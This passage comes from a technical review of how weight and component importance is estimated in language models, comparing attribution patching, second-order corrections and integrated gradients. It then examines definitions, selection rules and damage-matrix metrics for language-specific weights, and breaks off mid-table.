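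$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

where a is the original activation, a′ the replacement and M the measured output. With a′ = 0 and the loss as M, this is the first-order estimate for deleting a neuron or head. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component on a pair of prompts.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with exact patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated and true effects of all heads was between 0.35 and 0.72.

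Such errors can distort a ranking. One GPT-2 attention head that responds to repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on a task about names, but its linear estimate was 4.4 times too small, so it ranked 27th. A researcher who selected the top 20 heads by linear estimate would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the component, not to the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting a neuron's estimate with its local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction. This is consistent with the softmax result, because softmax comes immediately after the queries and keys and strongly affects them in particular.

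Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, computes that softmax exactly by recalculating the attention weights for each replaced query or key, and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes. To reduce accidental cancellation, AtP\* also repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

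RelP changes the backward pass more thoroughly. The forward pass stays the same, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, but the gradient comes from a simplified version of the network. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of each activation function as constants. With a constant divisor, scaling up a list of numbers appears to scale up the output, so normalisation no longer cancels the list's score.

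On 100 pairs of prompts about names, attribution patching had a Pearson correlation of 0.006 with exact patching for the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, while RelP reached 0.956. RelP also did better in the other seven models tested, with the largest gains for feed-forward outputs and for the vectors passed between layers.

RelP would not help with the query matrix, however, because it treats attention weights as constants. This blocks every gradient that reaches a query, so all the weights in W would score zero, individually as well as together. RelP also does not compute the derivative of the model's actual loss. The evidence for it is that its results agree with exact patching, and a researcher who wanted to use it on weights would have to test that agreement again.

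### Second-order corrections

Adding the curvature term is the most direct remedy. Zhang and Wang compute this term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation, without building the full matrix H. They differentiate the gradient in the direction δ, which gives Hδ. For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and correct each one separately. The table gives the percentage error for the top five components. The last column gives the error from averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations.

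| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction usually reduced the error, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshot and more than doubled it. On factual questions, most of the error remained. For Gemma, the five-step correction and the averaged gradient left almost the same error, so the number of steps probably does not explain the remaining error.

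The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term is a useful warning sign. For a single weight it is

$$\frac{|h\,w|}{2\,|g|},$$

which is 10 in the earlier example of a quadratic loss. A ratio near or above 1 means that curvature could change the size or sign of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms. The ratio also fails in the normalisation case. Because L(c) is constant, its second derivative is zero too, and the ratio is 0/0.

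The main obstacle to correcting the estimate is computation. By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting it for one head on one prompt takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while measuring the head's effect exactly takes one forward pass. The correction therefore takes more computation than the measurement it replaces, and the same is true for a single weight. Differentiating once in the direction of all the weights takes little computation, but for each weight i it gives the sum of h_ij w_i w_j over all j, which mixes the weight's own curvature with its interactions with every other weight.

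An appendix to *FAIR-Pruner* compares first-order and second-order scores in an image network with 92.26% accuracy. The pruning rule uses the first- or second-order score to protect sensitive channels and a separate score to choose candidates for removal. In the deepest layer, removing 20% of the channels lowered accuracy by 0.30 percentage points with the first-order score and 0.20 with the second-order score, but across all layers the difference was large.

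| Weights removed, first-order / second-order | Accuracy lost, first-order | Accuracy lost, second-order |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4% / 8.6% | 64.2 points | 24.9 points |
| 23.4% / 22.6% | 75.7 points | 43.3 points |
| 38.2% / 37.6% | 82.3 points | 82.1 points |

After three rounds of retraining, the two networks in the middle row reached 87.60% and 87.64%, so a pruning researcher could reasonably conclude that the simpler score is good enough. But someone looking for language-specific weights does not retrain the model, so the large gap before retraining is the relevant one.

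### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the trained value with the average slope between that value and zero. For one weight, with all the others fixed,

$$\Delta = L(0) - L(w) = -w\int_0^1 g(\alpha w)\,d\alpha,$$

where g(αw) is the gradient after multiplying the weight by α. The formula is exact whenever the loss changes smoothly along the path. In the quadratic example, w is 2 and the gradient at αw is 2α − 1.9. Its average over the path is −0.9, and −2 × −0.9 = 1.8, which is the true deletion effect.

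In practice, researchers average the gradient over a few points, which in the next table are the midpoints of five equal steps. The table shows the result of each method for the quadratic loss, the confident attention head and the normalised query. For the query, the gate multiplies the whole matrix, the measured quantity is the length of the normalised query relative to its normal length, and ε is a millionth of the query's mean square.

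| Quantity | Actual change | First-order | Second-order added | Integrated gradients, five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Attention to the preferred position | −0.5000 | −0.0005 | −0.0027 | −0.4989 |
| Length of the normalised query | −1 | about 0 | about 0 | −0.0002 |

The second-order term corrects the estimate for the quadratic loss but barely helps with the saturated softmax, where the curvature at the trained value is also tiny. Integrated gradients work for both, but with five evenly spaced points they fail on the normalised query because the points miss the last 1% of the path. Nearly all the change happens there, where the query becomes small enough for ε to matter.

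*IGU-LoRA* (2026) scores adapter weights with integrated gradients, partly to avoid the low scores that near-zero gradients produce. It notes that dividing the integration path into N steps takes N + 1 gradient evaluations for each weight. Like second-order corrections, this takes more computation than deleting the weight and running the model once.

Moving all the weights or activations along the path together avoids the separate runs. EAP-IG, a variant of attribution patching for the connections between components, takes this approach. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) does the same with adapters, scaling all their outputs together from off to on. Each output number comes from one row of an adapter's weight matrix, so its score is also a score for that row.

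But scores from the joint path divide the total effect of deleting all the parts among them, and do not estimate the effect of deleting just one. Suppose an output is the product of two parts, xy, and both equal 1. Deleting either part lowers the output by 1. On the joint path, both parts equal α as α rises from 0 to 1, so the gradient for each is α and its average is ½. Each part gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to 1, the effect of deleting both.

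### Measuring a sample of deletions

Deleting every weight individually would take too long, but testing a sample is practical. At the rate used earlier for the smallest LLaMA, one forward pass over 100,000 tokens takes about nine seconds on one GPU, so deleting 1,000 weights one at a time takes about two and a half hours. Running the scores and the deletions on the same text removes sampling differences, so any remaining mismatch comes from the linear estimate or from rounding. Rounding can matter because the effect of one weight may be smaller than the error of 16-bit arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues used 32-bit numbers for their check and set a minimum drop of 10⁻⁵ nats.

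A simple random sample would contain only about ten weights from the top 1%. The researcher should therefore sample the high-scoring weights separately and include different kinds of matrix, since query and key weights are more likely to have misleading scores. Kramár and colleagues use a similar procedure for activations. They measure the exact effect of each component, starting with the highest estimate, and remove those that have little effect despite a high estimate.

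Important weights with low scores are harder to find. If a researcher deletes 1,000 randomly chosen low-scoring weights and no deletion noticeably harms the model, the 95% upper limit on the share of low-scoring weights that matter is about 0.3%. If the low-scoring weights are the bottom 99% of a 6.7-billion-weight model, about 20 million of them could still matter. Kramár and colleagues get more information from each run by patching random subsets of the remaining components together, though effects within a subset can cancel out.

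Exact measurements of some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang and Wang describe Guided-AP, a method that learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a few exact results and corrects the other estimates. A study of languages could measure the effect of deleting the same sampled weights on Russian and English text, then check whether the score's error is the same size in both. If the error is larger in one language, as with the confident attention head, a difference in scores is not evidence of a difference in deletion effects.

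## What it means for a weight to be specific to a category

Researchers may call a weight "specific to Russian" because it matters a lot for Russian, because it matters more for Russian than for Spanish, or because it matters for nothing except Russian. A weight with one of these properties often lacks the others, so even an exact list of deletion effects for every weight and every language would not be enough to identify which weights are specific to Russian.

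### Importance, selectivity, necessity, sufficiency and exclusivity

The definitions below use Russian as the example and apply to sets of weights as well as single ones.

| Property | Meaning for Russian |
|---|---|
| Importance | Deleting the weight changes the loss on Russian by a large amount |
| Selectivity | The weight's activity, score or deletion effect is larger on Russian than on other languages |
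| Necessity | Without the weight, the model fails a stated test of Russian |
| Sufficiency | Restoring the weight or switching it on is enough to produce a stated behaviour in Russian |
| Exclusivity | Deleting the weight has no effect on any language except Russian |

A weight is specific to Russian if it is important for Russian and nearly exclusive to it.

A weight's importance is different from its selectivity. If deleting a weight adds one nat to the loss on every language, the weight is important but not selective. If deleting it adds 0.001 nats on Russian and nothing elsewhere, the weight is fully selective but has little importance. Importance also differs from necessity, which depends on a threshold. Suppose deleting one weight raises LLaMA-2's loss on Russian from 2.49 to 2.60 nats, which increases its perplexity from about 12 to 13.5. That is a large effect for one weight, but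 the model would still pass most tests of Russian.

A unit can also matter a lot for one category and very little on average. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an image network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and deleted a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class in 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points.

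The same study measured selectivity by activation:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\bar a_k - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{\bar a_k + \bar a_{\text{other}}},$$

where the two terms are the unit's average activation on class k and on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 on the rest gets 0.5. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found this index a good predictor of the largest accuracy drop on any single class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a much weaker correlation, about 0.22 in size, because many highly selective units turned out to be unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that deleting a selective unit does not always harm the class that the unit prefers.

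Necessity and sufficiency require separate experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two simple circuits. In the first, the output requires both A and B. Breaking either one breaks the output, so both are necessary, but when both are broken, repairing only one doesn't restore the output, so neither is sufficient. In the second, either A or B is enough to produce the output, so repairing either one is sufficient and neither is necessary.

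*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case of the second kind. It tests LAPE, a method that selects neurons by how often they are active in each language. Setting LAPE's 61 English neurons to their typical English values, while turning down the source language's neurons, made the model write English 97% of the time. But replacing the English neurons' activations with their averages on other languages did no measurable damage to the model's English. The neurons could help switch the model into English, but the model did not need them to predict English text.

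A result of this kind holds only for the conditions of the test. For example, several studies had judged the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain, unnecessary for recalling memories. Activating it can nevertheless be sufficient for recall, and *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* warns that researchers could have missed this by relying on those studies.

### Three hard cases

#### The embedding row of a Cyrillic token

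A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks up that row when the token appears in the text. English text never contains a Cyrillic token, so a Cyrillic token's row is exclusive by construction, and its gradient, score and deletion effect on English are all exactly zero.

This holds only if the row has no other use. Some models also use the table to predict the next token, comparing each row with the final list of numbers to get that token's logit, its score before softmax. In these models, zeroing a Cyrillic row sets that token's logit to zero even on English text, which changes the probabilities of all the other tokens. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) instead removes such rows from the softmax, so the remaining probabilities keep their proportions and only need rescaling to add up to one.

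Even a perfectly exclusive row is specific to a script rather than a language. Ukrainian and Bulgarian use many of the same tokens as Russian, so the row looks specific to Russian only if the comparison excludes both. The row also isn't necessary for Russian as a whole. If an engineer removes a token from the vocabulary and rebuilds the tokenizer properly, the tokenizer splits the same word into smaller pieces. *An Efficient Multilingual Language Model Compression through Vocabulary Trimming* (2023) uses the exclusivity of rows to shrink models by keeping only the tokens that occur in a sample of the target language.

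These rows make up very little of a large model. Singkul finds that 13.2% of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens can never appear in Thai or English text. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, each token's row has 4,096 weights, so the rows for these tokens hold about 17 million weights, or 0.26% of the model. Their existence doesn't show whether the other layers keep languages apart.

#### A weight active on all text but needed only for Russian

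Suppose a neuron is equally active in every language, but a later attention head uses its output only when the text is Russian. A method based on activation would classify the neuron as general, but its effect is specific to Russian. The loss on other languages does not depend on the neuron's output, so its first-order score for those languages would be zero, and deleting it would harm only Russian.

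Conversely, a neuron may be active only on Russian even though no later part of the model uses its output. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) object to activation-based methods for this reason and instead define language specificity by whether the model needs the neuron.

#### A weight with a spare for every language except Russian

Suppose a weight performs the same function in every language, and a second weight can take over that function in every language except Russian. Deleting the first weight then harms only the model's performance in Russian, because the second weight compensates in the other languages. The first weight is specific to Russian if we judge by the effects of deletion, but in the intact model it performs the same function for Russian as for Spanish.

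Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads in language models, which become active when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a task. They cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If backups did the same for every language except Russian, a weight that contributed equally to all languages would appear more than three times as important for Russian, because deleting it would remove its full contribution to Russian but only 30% of its contribution to the other languages.

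The first-order score could lead to a different conclusion. If the spare takes over only after a large disturbance, it hardly affects the gradient at the trained value, so the weight can score equally on all languages. Deleting the weight and its spare together would resolve the question, because the damage would then spread to the other languages. A researcher who wants to explain how the model processes Russian has to account for the spare, although an engineer who only wants to remove Russian from the model can ignore it.

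### Rules for selecting specific weights

All the common selection rules start from a table of scores with one column per language. They measure selectivity in the scores, and none of them directly tests necessity, sufficiency or exclusivity. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* acknowledges this for its own sets of weights, where "language-specific" means that a weight's importance is higher for one language, not that only one language uses it.

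#### Subtracting the other languages' top sets

Zhang and colleagues take the 1% of weights with the highest scores for each of six languages: Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese. If S_c is the top set for language c, the set specific to that language is

$$S_c^{*} = S_c \setminus \bigcup_{c' \neq c} S_{c'}.$$

The rule discards a weight if it is in any other language's top set, regardless of how much its scores differ between languages. A weight that ranks 0.9% from the top for Russian and 1.1% from the top for the other five languages counts as specific to Russian, while one that ranks first for Russian and just inside the top 1% for Korean does not.

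#### Choosing general units first

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, use a mean-absolute first-order score for each neuron and each language pair, such as Italian to English. They average each neuron's scores over all pairs and label the top 90% in each layer general. They then assign each remaining neuron i to every pair m for which

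$$\Theta^m(i) > k \cdot \max_{m'} \Theta^{m'}(i),$$

where Θ is the score and k is 0.7. A neuron with scores of 10, 8 and 3 therefore goes to the first two pairs. If k were 0, every pair with a positive score would get the neuron, and as k approaches 1 only the highest-scoring pair does.

The rule selects general neurons first, so all the specific ones come from the tenth of the layer with the lowest average scores. A neuron that scores very highly on one language pair and zero on the others can be classed as general because its average is high. The rule is meant to improve a translation system, and Xie and colleagues chose the 90% cutoff because it gave the best translations. They then train the model further with each specific neuron switched off for all pairs except its own, and this training makes the neurons exclusive.

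#### Removing only what all languages share

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, score attention heads with a gate m fixed at 1. Their score, LAHIS, counts an example only if the gate derivative is negative, which means that deleting the head should raise the loss:

$$\text{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\left[\max\left(0,\, -\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h}\right)\right].$$

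Setting negative predicted changes to zero before averaging keeps some of the sign information that the absolute value loses, but it ignores predicted decreases in loss. Suppose deleting a head is predicted to raise the loss by 3 on half the examples and lower it by 5 on the rest. The average predicted change is −1, so the model would be better without the head, but the head's score is 1.5.

In the model Aya-23-8B, general heads are those that rank in the top 4% for every language. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cutoff is the top 19%. A language's specific heads are those in its top 2% that are not general. This rule is much more lenient than Zhang and colleagues' subtraction. With ten languages, a head in the top 2% for nine of them still counts as specific to all nine if it misses the general cutoff for the tenth.

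#### Share of the total

A weight's share for language c is its score on c divided by its total over all languages. A researcher can select every weight whose share exceeds a cutoff. LAPE applies the same idea to activity. It divides the fraction of tokens on which a neuron is active in each language by the total of these fractions, and computes the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_c r_c \log r_c.$$

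Entropy is zero when one language has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal, so LAPE selects neurons with low entropy. Because shares don't reflect the size of the scores, a weight with scores of 0.002, 0 and 0 gets the same shares as one with scores of 200, 0 and 0. The rule therefore needs a separate minimum score to exclude weights that hardly matter.

### The rules applied to four weights

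Suppose a model has four weights with the following scores on languages A, B and C.

| Weight | A | B | C | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.36 |
| w2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| w3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| w4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The top two weights are w1 and w2 for A, w1 and w4 for B, and w1 and w2 for C. Subtraction leaves A with no weights. It removes w2 from A because w2 is also in C's top two, even though w2 scores six times as high on A as on C. Its score on C is only 1, but C's remaining weights score no higher. Subtraction keeps w4 for B, even though w4 scores just as high on A.

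The other rules give different answers. For the second row below, the general weights are the two with the highest averages, w1 and w4.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two, minus the other languages' top two | none | w4 | none |
| General half first, then k = 0.7 | w2, w3 | none | none |
| Top two, minus weights in every top two | w2 | w4 | w2 |
| Share above 0.6 | w2, w3 | none | none |

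Removing only the weights that all three languages share leaves w2 specific to both A and C. The share rule and the general-first rule give the same result here, but both include w3, which has the lowest average score of the four weights.

#### Changing the cutoff

After subtraction, A has no specific weights at any cutoff. If each top set has one weight, all three sets contain only w1. If each has three, A's and B's sets contain the same weights. B then loses w4, its only specific weight, because A's set now includes it too. Larger top sets can therefore yield fewer specific weights.

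Under the share rule, only w3 is specific to A at a cutoff of 0.8. At a cutoff of 0.45, w2, w3 and w4 are specific to A, and w4 is also specific to B. Under the general-first rule, if only w1 is labelled general, w4 becomes specific to both A and B. If three weights are labelled general, only w3 is specific to A.

#### Changing the number of languages

If the researcher leaves out C, subtraction classifies w2 as specific to A. Adding a language can only remove weights from the existing specific sets, because the new language's top set is also subtracted from them. A study with thirty languages will therefore tend to find smaller specific sets than a study with three, even in the same model.

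The meaning of a given share also depends on the number of languages. A weight that scores equally on all languages has a share of one third with three languages and one thirtieth with thirty. A share of 0.6 is therefore 1.8 times the even share with three languages and 18 times the even share with thirty.

*Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) selects neurons whose activation score for a language is more than two standard deviations above the average. If the average is over languages, no neuron can pass this threshold in a study with five languages or fewer, because even a neuron active in only one of five languages is at most two standard deviations above its average.

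#### Changing which languages are in the comparison

Suppose the researcher adds a language D that is closely related to A and has the same scores as A. The share of w2 for A falls from 0.75 to 0.43 and that of w3 from 1 to 0.5, so neither weight passes the 0.6 cutoff, even though the model and its scores on A have not changed.

This happens with real languages. Zhang and colleagues compared six languages, not including Ukrainian, and deleting their Russian set of weights also considerably damaged the model's Ukrainian. If they had included Ukrainian in the comparison, subtraction would probably have removed many of those weights from the Russian set.

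*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* did include two similar languages, Chinese and Japanese. Its method compares the distributions of a neuron's activations in seven languages, splits the languages into two groups, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. Of the neurons assigned to Chinese, 93.3% were also assigned to at least one other language, and 57.6% were assigned only to Chinese and Japanese. The set for Chinese alone was nearly empty, and disrupting it raised the loss on Chinese by about 0.01 nats, compared with 1.24 nats for the set shared with Japanese. If the study had left out Japanese, many of the shared neurons might have counted as specific to Chinese.

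### The damage matrix

Deleting each language's set in turn gives a damage matrix, whose entry $D_{ij}$ is the deletion effect of set i on language j. The diagonal entries measure how much deleting each set damages its own language, and the off-diagonal entries measure the damage to the other languages. If the sets are specific, the diagonal entries are large and the rest are close to zero.

This invented matrix, in nats, shows why the diagonal needs two comparisons.

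| Deleted set | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for A | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Set for B | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Set for C | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

The column for B shows that the set for B damages B more than the other sets do, but the set's row shows that it damages A even more. The column alone is therefore not enough to show that the set is specific to B. A set that is larger or contains more important weights can produce high values across its whole row, and a language that is easily damaged can have high values down its whole column. Using sets of equal size and comparing them with a random set helps separate these effects from specificity.

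Many studies fill the matrix with increases in perplexity instead of loss, which makes the columns hard to compare. If loss rises by 0.5 nats in two languages, perplexity rises by about 2 in a language where it started at 3, and by about 11 in one where it started at 17. The second language would look more than five times as badly damaged, even though the increase in loss is the same.

One way to summarise the matrix is to divide the diagonal by the average off-diagonal damage:

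$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\sum_i D_{ii}}{\sum_i \operatorname{mean}_{j \neq i} D_{ij}}.$$

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses this ratio. For the matrix above it is 1.20 / 0.65, or about 1.8, which does not show that B's set harms A more than it harms B. Adding up the diagonal can also hide a set that does almost nothing, such as the nearly empty Chinese set.

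The ratio is very sensitive to small off-diagonal values. In the same study, one group of neurons did 0.265 nats of damage to the target languages and had a selectivity of 203, while another did 0.295 nats and had a selectivity of 75. Most of the gap in selectivity comes from the average damage to other languages, which was 0.001 nats for the first group and 0.004 for the second.

### LangSpec-F1

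Le and Li summarise each row of the matrix with a score between 0 and 1, called LangSpec-F1. They use test scores instead of loss. Let s be the intact model's score on the target language, d the drop in that score after deletion, and d_max the largest drop on any other language. An improvement counts as a drop of zero. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are

$$P = \frac{d}{d + d_{\max}}, \qquad R = \frac{d}{s}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

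The precision P is high if the target language's score falls much more than that of the worst-affected other language. The recall R is the fraction of the target language's score that the model loses. F₁ is the harmonic mean of P and R, which is high only if both are high. The table gives invented cases in which all languages start from the same score.

| Target language loses | Worst-affected other language loses | P | R | LangSpec-F1 |
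|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything | Everything | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Half | A quarter | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A tenth | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Deleting outlier weights, which ruins the model in every language, can therefore score 0.67, while deleting a small set that harms only its own language scores 0.18. The single number mixes how much damage a deletion does with how selective the damage is, so P and R are more informative separately. Because P uses only the worst-affected other language, harm to one other language is enough to lower it, but P doesn't show how many languages are harmed. In the third row, the result is the same whether one other language loses a quarter of its score or every other language does.

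Recall has a further problem on multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses does not score zero. In one of Le and Li's experiments, deleting a set of Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on Belebele, a reading test, from 37.2% to 22.3%. English was the worst-affected other language, falling from 45.8% to 35.2% on a different test. These figures give a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. Guessing gives 25% on Belebele, so the model had lost all the Vietnamese ability that the test could detect, although a recall of 0.40 suggests that it kept more than half.

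For comparison, if a model started at 37.2% in every language and deletion reduced it to guessing in all of them, its LangSpec-F1 would be about 0.40. Measuring the drop as a fraction of the margin above chance better shows how much ability the model lost. Drops on different tests are still hard to compare, because ten points on an English exam and ten points on a Vietnamese reading test may not represent equal damage.

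If a weight has a backup for every language except Russian, neither the selectivity ratio nor LangSpec-F1 can distinguish it from a weight that is truly specific to Russian. Deleting either kind of weight produces a large entry for Russian and small entries for the other languages. To tell them apart, the matrix would need another row for deleting the weight and its backup together.

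## Studies that located language-specific weights and heads

Machine translation researchers were the first to compare first-order scores between kinds of text. They wanted to stop a system from losing one ability while it learned another. Researchers studying general language models then adopted the method and added deletion tests, which are the basis for most claims about language-specific weights.

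### Neurons in translation models

Gu and Feng (2020), in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on general text, mostly news, and then on a narrower field such as law or biomedicine. They scored the parts of each weight matrix with a mean-absolute first-order score and deleted them in order, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring parts. Deleting the highest-scoring parts first usually lowered translation quality faster, but in some matrices, deleting the lowest-scoring parts first did more harm at some point. Gu and Feng attributed this to scoring each part as if it acted independently of the others.

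A year later, Xie and colleagues computed the same kind of score separately for each language pair. Their first model translated in eight directions among English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch. They labelled 90% of the neurons general and trained the model further so that each pair used only the general neurons and the specific neurons assigned to it. They then repeated the procedure with a simpler score that requires no gradient, the average size of a neuron's activation. A second experiment covered translation from English into twelve European languages. The table gives average BLEU scores.

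| System | Eight directions | English into twelve languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multilingual model | 28.87 | 36.26 |
| Neurons assigned by activation size | 29.89 | 36.66 |
| Neurons assigned by first-order score | 30.12 | 36.58 |

Activation size did nearly as well as the first-order score in the first experiment and slightly better in the second, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the gradient. Neither experiment tested randomly assigned neurons, so some of the gain may come from the extra training, or from giving language pairs separate neurons, however those neurons are chosen.

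Xie and colleagues also tested the finished system by zeroing neurons. Zeroing a random 20% of the general neurons lowered every language pair's score by about 15 to 20 BLEU points. Zeroing half of one pair's specific neurons greatly reduced quality for that pair but only slightly reduced it for the others. However, the system already switched off each specific neuron for the pairs it was not assigned to, which limited the effect on those pairs. The first test also removed more neurons, 18% of a layer compared with at most 5% in the second.

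The comparison of the scores themselves is better evidence about the original model because it predates the further training. In the last encoder and decoder layers, neurons had similar scores for translation into Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related, but their scores for Finnish showed no obvious relation to either.

In *LANDeRMT*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from translation systems to general language models, mainly BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model with about 7 billion weights. They chose the four of its 30 layers where average activations changed most from one layer to the next, and computed first-order scores for the feed-forward neurons there. They classified the 90% of neurons whose scores varied least between languages as general, and assigned each of the others to the language on which it scored highest.

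Variance is a questionable measure here because it grows with the size of the scores. A neuron that scores 100 on one language and 110 on another has a variance of 25, while one that scores 0 and 2 has a variance of 1. The rule ranks the first neuron as more language-specific, although its scores differ by only 10%.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the selected neurons on 200,000 sentence pairs in each of ten directions. Average BLEU reached 24.8, compared with 22.6 when they trained the whole model. For four of the directions they also trained parts of the selection separately:

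| Neurons trained in the four layers | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| All | 25.5 |
| Language-specific only | 20.8 |
| General only | 26.1 |
| Both, with a mechanism that weights the two groups | 28.3 |

The language-specific neurons are only a tenth of the total, so their low result partly reflects how few weights could change. The best result also depends on the weighting mechanism, which the other versions lack. Zhu and colleagues did not delete one language's neurons and measure the effect on other languages, so their experiments show which neurons are useful to train but not which ones BLOOM relies on for a language.

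### A shared region in LLaMA-2

Zhang and colleagues applied the score to single weights in the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2 and tested it mainly by deleting weights. They added up the scores from further training on six languages. They then deleted the highest-scoring weights in each matrix, except the token embeddings, from the original model and tested it on texts in 30 languages.

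These are the results for Russian in the smaller model, whose perplexity was 12.06 before any deletion:

| Share of weights deleted | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17,596,800 | 12.06 | 12.07 |
| 3% | 170,777 | 12.06 | 13.73 |
| 5% | 102,640 | 12.07 | 18.50 |

The other languages followed the same pattern. Deleting the top 3% raised English perplexity from 7.65 to 16,573, while deleting a random 3% raised it to 8.36. Zhang and colleagues call the high-scoring set the model's core linguistic region. They also found that two unusually sensitive dimensions cause only part of the damage, since deleting other high-scoring dimensions often did serious harm too.

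The huge perplexities show that the model has broken down but don't reliably measure how badly. After the 1% deletion, the Russian loss is 16.7 nats, well above the 10.4 nats of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, so the damaged model is confidently wrong. Deleting 5% gives a lower loss of 11.5 nats, but this is unlikely to mean that the larger deletion left more of the model's Russian intact.

### Retraining after the deletion

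The next experiment tested whether the model could recover. Zhang and colleagues deleted 1% of the weights and trained the model on Chinese text from the question-and-answer site Zhihu. In one version, the deleted weights were frozen at zero, and in another, training could change them. In a control version, they deleted and froze the lowest-scoring 1% instead. They tested the models on Chinese text from WeChat and English web text.

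| Chinese training samples | Top 1% frozen | Top 1% trainable | Bottom 1% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity on Chinese** | | | |
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 254,772,480 | 6.45 |
| 2,000 | 674 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 50,000 | 9.13 | 6.18 | 6.18 |
| 200,000 | 6.25 | 5.60 | 5.58 |
| **Perplexity on English** | | | |
| 0 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 | 158,431 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| 50,000 | 12,455 | 31.6 | 29.0 |
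| 200,000 | 5,302 | 449 | 488 |

When training could change the deleted weights, training on 2,000 Chinese samples restored the model's English as well as its Chinese. Its English loss was then only 0.03 nats higher than the control's had been before training. Chinese text from Zhihu contains little that could teach a model English, so most of the model's English must have survived in the weights that were never deleted.

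Zhang and colleagues conclude that the region encodes competence in many languages. The recovery is strong evidence that the model needs these weights for both languages, but weaker evidence that the weights store knowledge of language, because so little training repaired them. They might instead do something simpler that the rest of the network depends on, such as keeping activations at the right scale.

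With the weights frozen at zero, the model relearned Chinese slowly and its English stayed very poor. Some of the decline in English is ordinary forgetting, since the control also reached a perplexity of 488 after 200,000 Chinese samples. Freezing the region raised the English loss by a further 2.4 nats at that point, and by 6.1 nats after 50,000 samples. It would have been useful to also test freezing a random 1% of weights, because a model can most easily do without low-scoring weights.

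### Separate sets for six languages

To find weights specific to one language, Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% of weights for each of the six languages and removed any that were also in another language's top 1%. Deleting the remaining Russian weights raised perplexity on Russian from 12.1 to 41.4, a loss increase of 1.23 nats. Perplexity rose from 9.4 to 22.6 on Ukrainian (0.88 nats) and from 14.9 to 16.3 on Italian (0.09 nats).

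They published the results for all six sets as perplexities in eleven languages. Converting these perplexities to nats gives a damage matrix. The last column shows the worst-affected of the five tested languages that were not used in the selection.

| Deleted set | Arabic | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Vietnamese | Worst-affected other language |
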